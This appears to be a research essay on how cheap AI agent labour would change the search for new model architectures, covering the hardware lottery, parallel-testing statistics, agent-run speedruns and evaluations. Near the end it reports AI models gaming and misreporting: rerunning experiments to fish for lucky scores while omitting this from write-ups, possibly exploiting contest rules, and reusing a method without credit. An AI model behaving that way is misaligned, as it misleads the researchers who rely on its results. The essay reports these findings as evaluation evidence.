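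In June 2026 MiniMax released M3, which uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* that they chose a sparse form of ordinary attention partly to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. Their 109-billion-parameter model, trained on 3 trillion tokens, matched full attention on benchmarks. By October the company had a successor with sparse attention in all 60 layers.

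### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were badly suited to multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. The field took off only after researchers started using GPUs, originally developed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

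Chips built for today's networks can hold back other designs. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in repeated steps instead of writing it token by token. Hooker admits that it is hard to tell whether a neglected idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Her clearest examples are ideas that eventually succeeded, so they can't show how many good ideas were never tried again.

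Part of the problem is missing software, and AI systems can now write much of it. PyTorch's *KernelFalcon* describes agents that wrote correct kernels (GPU programs for a single operation) for all 250 tasks in a standard benchmark, though a correct kernel may still be slow. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, reports that a group of agents solved all 235 problems in a benchmark drawn from real models. That benchmark compares each kernel's speed with existing software and with the theoretical limit of the chip. New architectures suit this automation well because a researcher can write a slow version of an operation in a few lines and check the fast version against it.

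MiniMax's sparse attention shows how much a good kernel can matter. GPUs do arithmetic much faster than they fetch data, so a kernel is fast only if it does many operations on each byte it fetches. The obvious method takes each token in turn and fetches the blocks of earlier text that token needs. If six attention heads share stored data, as in M2, this method allows about 6 operations per byte. Lai and colleagues instead fetched each block once and processed all the tokens that needed it, which allows about 85 operations per byte. Both methods do the same arithmetic, so the whole gain comes from the labour of designing a better kernel.

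But the hardware also influenced the design. Letting every attention head choose individual tokens would be more precise, but it would be hard to turn into the large multiplications that GPUs do best. MiniMax's model therefore chooses blocks of 128 tokens, and several heads share each choice. On a text of a million tokens, the method cuts the arithmetic for attention by a factor of 28.4, but it makes reading the text only 14.2 times as fast and writing new text only 7.6 times as fast.

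Making kernels cheaper to write weakens the hardware lottery most for designs that are slow only because nobody has optimised them. Better code gives limited help to a design that needs many small steps in sequence, and such a design may need a different chip. Hooker put the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million and the time at two to three years. Cheap AI labour might reduce the design cost, but a company would still have to manufacture the chip and believe that the architecture would remain in use long enough to pay for it.

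### Hundreds of variants at once

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* that research groups choose small, safe improvements because skilled people are scarce, development takes months and many attempts fail. He predicts that as AI takes over the work, teams that used to spend months on one variant of an architecture will test hundreds at the same time, and he says that some already do.

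Drexler's argument also covers work beyond testing variants of one model. AI systems now mostly pass information to each other as text, and he thinks they would work better if they shared their internal representations directly. Building such a system takes months of expert work on adapters, attention and training methods. If automation cut that to days, he argues, a team would have much less reason to keep improving a design whose limits are already obvious.

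He gives no figures for compute. His prediction is much more plausible for small tests than for large ones. Putting 300 variants through the quickest scaling test would cost about $81,000. Careful tuning plus a billion-parameter run for each variant would cost $5.6 million to $8.3 million, which a large company could easily afford. Training all 300 as thoroughly as M2 would cost nearly $1 billion.

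### Would the parts fit together?

Thane, the sceptic in the LessWrong thread, had already objected to this kind of argument. A new component has to work with everything else in the system. Suppose it needs the model's internal data in one format, but an existing trick speeds up training by storing that data in another. The laboratory must then drop one or find a clever way to combine them. Thane expected thousands of such conflicts, and thought only senior researchers who understand the whole system could resolve them.

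AI's recent record with large programs counts against part of this. *VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at NVIDIA in which agents wrote a complete set of deep-learning software in about two months. The software has around 200,000 lines of code, including tests, and spans the layers from the commands researchers type down to GPU memory management. People set the goals and priorities but didn't review individual changes. The software was used to train three small models.

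The project also had the kind of trouble that Thane described. Xu and colleagues call it a "Frankenstein" effect, in which parts that work on their own are slow when combined. Some bugs appeared only after many training steps, when the program reused memory it hadn't cleared. One attention kernel was 1.54 times as fast as the standard one in one setting, but only 0.67 times as fast in another. Agents have improved since the paper came out in January, but the example still shows that a system can pass every local test and not work well as a whole.

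Agents building VibeTensor could check their results against those of PyTorch, the established software. Agents rewriting an existing program can likewise check the new version against the old one, which helps them deal with conflicts between pieces of code. But a new architecture is supposed to change the model's behaviour, so a laboratory can't use an old version to check whether two improvements still help when combined. It has to train the model to find out, and training a smaller model may not be enough, as the winning combination in the Tencent study showed.

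Open models are better evidence about architecture, because companies have repeatedly fitted each other's components into their own systems. Models from Tencent, Mistral, Baidu and Z.ai use DeepSeek's sparse attention. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash and Upstage's Solar model use Moonshot AI's Kimi Delta Attention. Raschka also lists a version of Kimi K3 in which Moonshot converted 24 attention layers to sparse attention after the original training. Failed attempts rarely become public, so nobody knows how often this works, but the difficulty of fitting parts together clearly hasn't stopped companies from changing something as basic as attention.

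Thane may still be right that deciding which parts belong together takes good judgement. MiniMax estimates that a system built on its M2.7 model handles 30 to 50 per cent of the company's daily work on reinforcement-learning experiments. But Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that researchers define each experiment first, and that outsiders can't reproduce the estimate. The model does a large share of the labour by reading logs, debugging code and adjusting settings, but people still choose the architecture.

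### Which barriers would remain?

Suppose a new design needs $1 million of labour for writing, tuning, kernels and serving software, which is about what four engineers on $500,000 a year cost for six months. It also needs $26,000 of compute for tuning, plus one large test. If labour becomes ten times cheaper, the same budget covers more designs, but how many more depends on the size of that test:

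| Largest test | Cost per design now | Cost with cheap labour | Increase in designs tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of one trillion tokens at M2's size | $1.14 million | $0.24 million | 4.8 × |
| Full training run at M2's size | $4.2 million | $3.3 million | 1.3 × |
| Run of 10²⁵ operations | $20 million | $19 million | 1.05 × |

The $1 million is a guess, but the pattern holds for any similar figure. Cheap labour would remove most of the cost of writing a design and its kernels, supervising the tuning and adapting the serving software. It would not supply the compute for large runs like those that exposed the weaknesses of MiniMax's first hybrid, or make a GPU good at operations it wasn't built for. Later training would become easier to adapt, but would still need compute. A laboratory with cheap labour could therefore run medium-sized trials of nearly five times as many designs, but could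 put hardly any more through a near-frontier run. It would have to reject a much larger share of them based on smaller tests.

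## How much is gained by testing more designs at once?

A laboratory that tests five times as many designs will find a better one, but usually not five times better. Suppose the designs' true gains, such as the percentage of compute each saves, follow a normal distribution, and tests measure them perfectly. The best of 10 designs is then on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The second tenfold increase adds only 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 1.0 for the first.

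These small gains can still matter a lot if most designs are bad, as most changes to the transformer seem to be. If the average design wastes 5 per cent of compute and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the best of 10 saves 2.7 per cent, the best of 100 saves 7.5 per cent and the best of 1,000 saves 11.2 per cent.

AI agents show similar diminishing returns when a program can score their work. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave about 100 separate agents the same 12 tasks, including writing GPU kernels and formal proofs, and kept the best result for each task. The best of 20 agents achieved 60 to 94 per cent of the improvement that the best of about 100 did. The normal model predicts 74 per cent.

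### When a few designs are far better than the rest

Very large gains are almost impossible under a normal distribution. Under a Pareto distribution, the share of designs with a gain above x falls in proportion to x^(−α), so when α is low, huge gains are rare but not negligible. The expected gain from the best of N designs then grows roughly as N^(1/α). The rows below are in different units, so only the growth along each row can be compared across rows.

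| Distribution of gains | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Pareto, α = 3 (multiples of the smallest gain) | 3.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |
| Pareto, α = 2 (multiples of the smallest gain) | 5.7 | 17.7 | 56 |

With α = 2, testing ten times as many designs makes the best one about three times as good, so each tenfold increase adds more than the one before. Each extra test still adds less than the last, because each tenfold increase takes ten times as many tests as the previous one but adds only about three times as much.

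Nobody has measured α for neural-network designs, but Azevedo, Deng and colleagues estimated it for a search engine. In *A/B Testing* (2018), they analysed about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's Bing and found a tail equivalent to an α between 1 and 2. Past progress in AI also seems to have come mostly from a few changes. Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88 per cent of the gain in efficiency to two changes, although much of their benefit appeared only at large scale.

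### Noisy tests on a fixed budget

If a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips tests more designs, it has less compute for each one, so each result is less reliable. The highest score then reflects luck as well as the quality of the design. If true gains and test errors are normally distributed, the expected true gain from picking the top scorer is the expected true gain of the best design tested, multiplied by the correlation between test results and true gains.

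To put numbers on this, let the true gains have a variance of 1 and the test noise a variance of 0.01 × N. Each test of 100 designs then has as much noise as there is real variation between designs. The correlation is 1/√(1 + 0.01 × N), which gives:

| Designs tested | Expected best with perfect tests | Correlation of test with truth | Gain from apparent winner | Gain with ten times the compute |
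|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.95 | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.82 | 1.84 | 2.19 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.71 | 1.77 | 2.39 |
| 300 | 2.88 | 0.50 | 1.44 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 2.29 |

If labour becomes cheap enough for a laboratory to write 50 designs instead of 10, its gain rises by a quarter. Beyond that, more designs only leave fewer chips for testing each one, and with 1,000 designs the laboratory does worse than with 10. With ten times the compute, the best number of designs rises to about 300 and the gain to about 2.5.

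This is only an illustration, and the 0.01 is arbitrary. The model assumes that gains and errors are normally distributed, that errors are independent, and that doubling the compute for a test halves the variance of its noise. It also assumes that the laboratory splits its compute evenly and adopts a single winner. The model leaves out errors that more small tests can't reduce, such as those from scaling curves that cross.

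Careful tests matter less if a few designs bring very large gains. If gains follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2, the best of 1,000 designs would typically have a gain 38 times the smallest. If the smallest gain is 1 and the noise is the same as before, the largest error among the 1,000 tests would be only about 10, so even very rough tests would usually find the best design.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues prove a related result for a company that adopts every idea whose test result is good enough, assuming that the gains from different ideas add together. If α is above 3, the company should run a few large tests, because a tiny test is unlikely to change its decision about an idea. If α is below 3, it should run many small tests. They concluded that Bing's tests were larger than they needed to be.

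*The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the opposite case. A company with 1,000 branches considers an idea that it expects to lower revenue by 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. By the paper's formula, a test in 100 branches is worth about 19 times as much as a test in 10, so ten small tests of ten such ideas would be worth only about half as much as one large test of one idea. Which example is closer to AI research depends on how common very large gains are, which is unknown.

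### Testing in rounds

An even split wastes compute on designs that are obviously bad. A better method is successive halving, which Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied to the choice of training settings. It works like this:

1. Divide the total compute equally between the rounds. With 64 designs there are six rounds.
2. Split the first round's compute evenly among all the designs and compare their results.
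3. Drop the worse half, and use the next round's compute to continue training the others.
4. Repeat until one design is left.

Suppose the budget is 100 units and, as in the table, a test with one unit has a noise variance of 1. With an even split, each of the 64 designs would get 1.6 units. With successive halving, each gets only 0.26 units in the first round, but the two finalists end up with 16.4 units each in total. The main risk is dropping the best design early, although it survives the first cut a little under nine times in ten.

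Even two rounds help a lot. If the laboratory spends half its budget on all 100 designs and the other half on the best ten, I estimate its gain rises from about 1.8 to 2.2. To match that with an even split, it would need roughly three times the compute. With 1,000 designs, the gain rises from 1.0 to about 2.0. Testing in rounds therefore greatly reduces the harm from having far too many designs, but 1,000 designs still do no better than 100.

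Jamieson and Talwalkar report that successive halving typically reached about the same accuracy as other methods in a tenth of the time. An even split has to give every design enough compute to tell the winner from its closest rival. Suppose there are 1,024 designs, and it takes 1,000 training steps to tell the winner from one close rival but only 10 to tell it from any of the others. By Jamieson and Talwalkar's formulas, successive halving is guaranteed to find the winner with about 225,000 steps, and an even split with 1,024,000.

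AI laboratories already test ideas in rounds, with larger and much more expensive runs in each round. In the earlier attention-layer example, the cost of a run rose a hundredfold with each step up in size, to about $2.2 million at the third size. A laboratory that spent about the same amount at each size could test 10,000 designs at the smallest size, 100 at the next and one at the largest, for about $6.7 million in total. The same money would pay for only three of the largest runs.

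Labour costs make this impractical today. If each design took a researcher a week, 10,000 designs would cost nearly $100 million. At the earlier price of $640 for 40 hours of an agent's work, they would cost $6.4 million. But the laboratory would have to reject 99 per cent of the designs after the cheapest test. If the best designs look worse than average at the model size used in that test, they will be rejected, however many there are.

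Varying how early the cuts come can reduce this risk. *Hyperband* (2016) runs successive halving several times, with versions ranging from one that starts with many designs and cuts most of them early to one that trains a few designs in full. This uses more compute than running only the right schedule, but a laboratory usually doesn't know the right schedule in advance.

### Why taste acts like a larger budget

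A researcher with good taste rejects bad designs before they use any compute. *Pseudocode for the model*, a set of draft notes for a simulation of AI takeoff, uses a simple version of this. A team with taste T draws T experiments at random from a pool of 10,000 and runs the best one. If the gains from experiments were normally distributed, a team with T = 10 would choose experiments that were on average 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean, before running any of them.

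Real judgement is less reliable, but it can still be worth a lot of compute. Suppose agents write 1,000 designs, and a researcher's guesses about them have a correlation of 0.5 with their true gains. The laboratory tests the 50 most promising designs with the original budget and uses both the guesses and the test results to pick a winner. Its gain is about 2.6, compared with 1.8 for 50 designs chosen at random. That is slightly more than it would gain from ten times the compute without the guesses. A correlation of 0.3 still gives about 2.4. These estimates assume that the researcher's mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the tests, which may be false if the researcher learned from similar small tests.

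Ranking proposals before testing them is the most promising way for labour to replace compute, because reading and ranking 1,000 proposals uses hardly any experiment compute. This is also why *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines experimental taste as a multiplier on compute. A researcher who reaches an expert's result with half the compute has twice the expert's taste. The best model tested scored 2.3.

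### Duplicated work

A thousand agents may keep having the same few ideas, whereas we have so far assumed that each design is independent of the others. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to repeat ideas because, as Trammell points out, they share biases. He thinks a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

In the normal model, if the true gains of any two designs have a correlation of 0.5, the best design's expected lead over the mean is multiplied by √0.5. The best of 1,000 designs is then expected to be only 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as the best of 55 independent designs. Real agents' ideas may overlap even more. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), increasing a group from three agents to seven raised a measure of the number of distinct ideas only from about 3.1 to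 3.3.

Sharing notes doesn't always prevent duplication. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that could read each other's notes and results while rewriting a program. Within 13 minutes they built the same two features twice, and the second copies did not improve the best score. In one case, the duplicate work began before either agent could see the other's attempt. In the other, one agent had claimed the task in the notes, but its partner had to reread the right note to find out.

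Sharing results can also make agents copy each other too much. In the experiments by Wang, Chen and colleagues, ten teams of ten agents did 27 per cent better on average than 100 separate agents. On the four tasks where the researchers also tried one team of 100, the ten small teams beat it by 8 to 30 per cent. Members of a small team learn from each other's results, but a large team tends to settle on one solution. Separate teams keep some variety, so the best of them can still be much better than the average.

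Growth economists represent duplicated research effort with one exponent, λ. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, the rate of new ideas is proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers. If λ = 1, ten times as many researchers produce ideas ten times as fast. If λ is below 1, they produce ideas less than ten times as fast because some of their work is duplicated, which Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* calls the "stepping on toes effect".

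Estimates of λ for AI research are mostly guesses. In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, a co-author calls 0.4 about the harshest penalty he has heard of and thinks it came from studies of software engineering. Greenblatt estimates that labour grew by three or four orders of magnitude, or about two after accounting for duplicated work, which implies a λ between 0.5 and 0.67. Ten times as many researchers would contribute 2.5 times as much at λ = 0.4 and 4.7 times as much at 0.67.

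No single value of λ is likely to hold for every size of team. A λ of 0.4 is believable when it implies that a thousand researchers achieve as much as a hundred who work 2.5 times as fast, but not when it implies that they achieve only as much as one researcher who works 16 times as fast. Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied how returns change as research becomes more parallel, and suggests doing so by giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of agents.

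A few small experiments have tested something close to this. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that four agents in parallel did better than one on three of four tasks, by 21 per cent on one of them. On the fourth, improving the training of a small language model, four agents did no better than one. Better coordination can help. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared experience and had specialised roles wrote GPU kernels that took 1.9 to 27.5 per cent less time to run than kernels written by agents working independently.

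### Improvements that don't combine

Counting only the best idea underestimates the gain if a model can use several improvements at once. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas with an average gain of zero and a standard deviation of 1 per cent, and it can test them perfectly. It gains 2.5 per cent if it can use only one idea, but 40 per cent if it can use every helpful idea and the gains add up.

Most research lies in between. Two ways to speed up attention usually compete for the same place in the model, but a model may benefit from both a better attention layer and better training data. If the 100 ideas compete for ten places, with ten ideas for each, the total gain is about 15 per cent. With 1,000 ideas for the same ten places, it is about 25 per cent, so ten times as many ideas produce only 1.6 times the gain. If the extra ideas opened up new places instead, the gain would be ten times as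 large.

Cheap labour is therefore worth much more if it finds new kinds of improvement than if it produces more variants of a familiar part. Even improvements to different parts of a system may conflict, as the parts of VibeTensor did. The draft takeoff notes also list improvements that later become obsolete, for example when a laboratory changes to an architecture that no longer uses them, so that the earlier gains are lost.

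### Why faster thought is worth more than more workers

Many discoveries depend on earlier ones. If a laboratory tests 100 designs at once, the best will be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If it instead tests ten, develops ten more from the best, and repeats this for ten rounds in all, it gains 1.5 standard deviations per round, or 15 in total. This assumes that new ideas stay as good as the first ones and that the gains add up. If each round gained half as much as the one before, the total would be about 3.1, still more than the gain from testing all 100 at once.

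Researchers can't always get more rounds of experiments by adding chips. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run gives researchers more chances to learn from results, whereas a bigger cluster only lets them run more experiments in each round. Trammell adds that parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts, so some of its running time can be reduced only by better technology, such as faster chips.

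Adding researchers has the same limitation. Suppose each round takes a week of thought and a week of running ten tests, so a laboratory completes 26 rounds a year. If its researchers think ten times as fast, a round takes 1.1 weeks and the laboratory completes about 47 a year. If it has ten times as many researchers instead, it still completes 26 rounds, but tests 100 designs in each. Under the noise model, with the same total compute for the year, the faster researchers make about 1.75 times as much progress as before, while the larger group makes only about 1.2 times as much.

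Someone who works ten times as fast can do the work of ten people one task after another, knowing the result of each task before starting the next. Ten people working at the same time at normal speed don't have that advantage.

But extra working time helps only if the worker can use it well. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that doubling an agent's session on one machine-learning task from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents together for 6 hours scored 5.4 points more than one agent alone for the same time. The agents ran on a fairly small model that may have stopped producing new ideas.

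In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) found less difference between working longer and working in parallel. They trained a model to work in organisations of up to nine agents and compared these with a single agent that could write as much text in total. The single agent achieved about four fifths of the organisations' improvement, and the organisations reached similar scores in about a third of the time. A laboratory with many agents can therefore save time on work that divides easily, even if each agent is no faster. In this study, the work that divided easily was mostly knowledge work, and the organisations did not help on the coding benchmarks.

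## What have AI agents found when set to improve algorithms?

Automated searches for better neural networks are older than AI agents. In neural architecture search, a program proposes designs, trains each one briefly and uses the scores to choose what to try next. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published an influential version in 2017. Their program chose the layer sizes and connections of a small network for recognising images. It trained 12,800 designs and used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or nearly 540,000 GPU-hours. By 2019 researchers had cut the compute needed to a few GPU-days, mainly by letting candidate designs share one set of parameters instead of training each from scratch.

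Few of the designs found by automated search became standard. People had built the search spaces from parts that already worked, so most designs in them were decent and the best was only slightly better. In 2019 Li and Talwalkar found that picking designs at random did about as well as some leading search methods. Many winning designs also had irregular connections that made them slow on GPUs. One exception was EfficientNet, a widely used family of image networks from 2019. In language models, the most durable result is probably ReLU², a one-line change that a search at Google found in 2021. It squares the output of a simple function in a transformer's feed-forward layers, which makes the model learn faster.

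### Agents that rewrite code

Language models can search for better algorithms by changing program code, which allows far more kinds of change than choosing from a fixed set of layers. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works on problems where a program can score the answers. A language model proposes changes to existing code, the scoring program tests each new version, and the best versions become starting points for the next round.

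The 1 per cent saving in Gemini's training time came from a matrix-multiplication kernel that AlphaEvolve made 23 per cent faster, according to a Google DeepMind announcement quoted in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 per cent of training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel couldn't have saved much more than that. But the gain did hold at full scale, and because the new kernel did the same calculation as the old one, nobody had to extrapolate from small models.

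Later systems have had similar successes. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that TTT-Discover, which keeps training a language model while it works on a problem, had beaten the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at very little cost. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a small model that helps a larger one generate text, and that the resulting improvements made generation over 15 per cent more efficient. These reports are hard to compare with human effort, and METR (2026) warns that they are biased towards successes.

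### Searches for new attention layers

ASI-Arch, a system built largely at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, used the same kind of loop to search for new linear attention architectures. It proposed a design, trained a small model with it, analysed the result and started again. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* that it ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 designs they call state of the art. The best one improved on DeltaNet, an earlier form of linear attention, by nearly three times as much as Mamba-2 did. The search used about 20,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $40,000 at $2 an hour.

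The paper was first titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* and claimed to have found a scaling law for scientific discovery. Critics thought both claims were far too grand for small differences between models with at most a few hundred million parameters, and the current abstract makes neither. The comparison with Mamba-2 is also less impressive than it sounds, because three times a small gain may still be small. The best of 1,773 noisy results will usually look better than it is.

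*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extended the search to training data and training algorithms. Its architecture search started with about 150 notes drawn from 100 papers on linear attention and related designs. The system also checked that no design had access to the tokens it was supposed to predict, which would give it a very low loss without learning anything. Each test took hours of GPU time, and five designs went on to larger tests.

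A project from October 2026 spent more effort on choosing each experiment. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes 16 research agents, all running on GPT-6 Astra and limited to 80 rounds of research in total. Up to eight agents worked at once, but they proposed ideas one at a time to avoid repeating each other. After the first 16 rounds, a formula chose which agent went next, favouring agents that had done well and those that had had few turns. Designs that needed more compute per token were trained on fewer tokens, so a design couldn't win just by using more compute. The search used models of about 150 million parameters, and the team then tested the best design at 1.3 billion.

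Even that larger size is close to the 1.2 billion parameters at which tests in the Tencent study could show whether a change helped but not which change helped most. No leading model is publicly known to use an architecture that agents found, though companies may use such designs without saying so.

### Autoresearch and the NanoGPT speedrun

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, which lets an agent edit the training script of a small language model, train for five minutes, and keep the edit if the loss falls. Karpathy reported that an agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped. These changes also worked in a model with twice as many layers, and together they cut the time to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Many of them corrected settings Karpathy had chosen badly, such as the learning-rate schedule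 for one group of parameters or the starting values of the network.

Others have since used autoresearch to train the AI researcher as well as the model it works on. *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* describes using reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model to propose better edits, with the experiments' results as the reward.

The NanoGPT speedrun has a longer record, and people and agents compete in it on the same task. Contestants train a language model of 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 successive records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. In April, METR (2026) classified each record, with help from Claude, by how deep the idea was and where it came from:

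| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | A new version of FlashAttention | 6.7 × |
| Adapted, with significant changes | Skip connections from an image network | 3.0 × |
| Invented in the speedrun | The Muon optimiser | 1.6 × |

Muon, an optimiser (the method that turns each batch of data into corrections to the parameters), later helped train leading models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But shallow and moderate ideas, such as changing a setting or switching to a faster library, gave a speed-up of about 21-fold. Deeper ideas multiplied that by only about 1.5, bringing the total to 31-fold. Inventions became more common once contestants had caught up with published research, rising from one of the first 20 records to a third of the later ones.

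Four of the 77 records credit an AI system, and METR rated all four shallow or moderate. The systems made changes such as improving kernels and tuning the training schedule. One of them, Station, also found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contestant had spotted. None of the four records was an invention, but if a third of recent records are inventions, four picked at random would include none about one time in five. The lack of inventions is therefore weak evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people. Each of the four also credits a human, and nobody knows how much that person contributed or how many failed attempts came first.

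People put a lot of work into the speedrun too. The Decoder's *metr introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when ai agents become* reports METR's estimate that each 1 per cent speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR stresses that this number is very uncertain. By August the total speed-up had reached about 33-fold, equal to about 350 successive 1 per cent gains, or around 5,600 hours of work on this estimate. Most of that time went into ideas that failed, and cheap agents could do this kind of work in large quantities.

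### What separates strong agents from weak ones

The company Prime Intellect tested agents on a different track of the speedrun. In this track, the architecture and data are fixed, and contestants try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible by changing only the optimiser, the starting values and related settings. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, reports 153 runs by 18 models, each run using eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. The table shows the share of that gap closed by the best run of each of five models.

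| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed in the end | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41 per cent | 82 per cent | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36 per cent | 54 per cent | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24 per cent | 52 per cent | 3.6 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 per cent | 39 per cent | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 per cent | 36 per cent | 6.1 days |

Fable 5's run, which closed four fifths of the gap, would cost only about $3,300 in GPU time at $2 an hour. The winning ingredients resembled methods already in the literature, so not all of the improvement was discovery. Chance also matters, since two runs by the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day.

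Almost all the models had the same good ideas, and the strong ones did better because they tested those ideas more carefully. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run or when their own bug made it look bad. Grok 4.5, for instance, twice dropped a useful kind of normalisation because of its own errors. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results, removed parts that had stopped helping, and retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. When Fable 5 could find no single change that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

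Agents have done worse on the speedrun's main track, which is scored on training time. Prime Intellect cites a benchmark, NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s and recovered less than a tenth of the progress humans had made in five months.

In a similar contest, contestants train a network to 94 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, as fast as possible on one GPU. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes over the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable found more substantial changes. METR lists Fable's time of 1.828 seconds as an unacknowledged record, partly because Fable may have exploited the rules.

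### Have discoveries become more frequent?

If agents were finding many new improvements, public records should be broken more often. In an August study, METR looked for a change of pace around January 2026 in as many fields as it could find data for. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. The file-transfer program cURL, for example, had 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026, 15 of them credited to AI. Progress in mathematics had probably sped up too, though METR found that harder to measure.

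METR collected seven series of optimisation results, which show no clear acceleration. They include the NanoGPT and CIFAR-10 speedruns, the strength of the chess program Stockfish, and a prize for compressing a fixed piece of Wikipedia. Software improvements have added about 50 rating points a year to Stockfish since 2013, with no recent change in pace, and the only improvement credited to a language model made it 0.6 per cent faster. Nobody has beaten the compression record since October 2023. Progress on NanoGPT sped up in September 2025, possibly because people were using AI without saying so, but it had been slow for the eight months before.

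METR was puzzled by this, given how easily systems such as TTT-Discover seemed to break records. One explanation it suggests is that people have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities with AI than on speeding up chess programs. Another is that the models may be better at some kinds of problem than others. The data are also patchy. Agents collected and analysed them, and METR expects some mistakes remain.

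In AI research, the most important explanation is secrecy, since a laboratory that finds a better training method has good reason not to publish it. Anthropic also limits how much Fable 5 will help outsiders develop leading language models. Those limits could slow public progress without affecting the company's own. They might also lower Fable 5's scores in outside tests, although the model came first in Prime Intellect's. Progress inside laboratories could therefore be much faster than the public record shows.

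### Rediscovering a published method

In a speedrun, agents start with working code and get a clear score. InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI, asks them for a research contribution instead. The researchers took a recently published training method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. They checked that the models being tested had never seen the method, then asked each one to invent something as good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results.

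Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours, worth $6,000 at $2 an hour, and no internet access. They had to come up with an idea, implement it, run and interpret the experiments, and improve on a strong baseline. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. At equal training time, and counting only the changes that the task allowed, the figure was 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

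Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated nearly identical runs until random variation produced a good score. The transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol did not mention its reruns at all in its own. Both models described in detail mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the older work they had drawn on. A laboratory would therefore need skilled people to check every result, which removes part of the saving from cheap agents.

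A lack of ideas can't be the only problem, because models exposed to SDPO also fell short. Newer models had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. In a separate test, the researchers gave Fable 5 the paper, and it still didn't match the published score. Poor implementation and abandoning a good method too early were therefore part of the problem. Prime Intellect saw the same faults in its weaker agents.

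The 15 per cent figure somewhat understates how well agents compare with people. SDPO worked well enough to publish, but many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would also have found nothing. A fairer comparison would give several teams the same task and budget. The test also covers only one method so far, though Owen and Bye plan to repeat it with more papers. They note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

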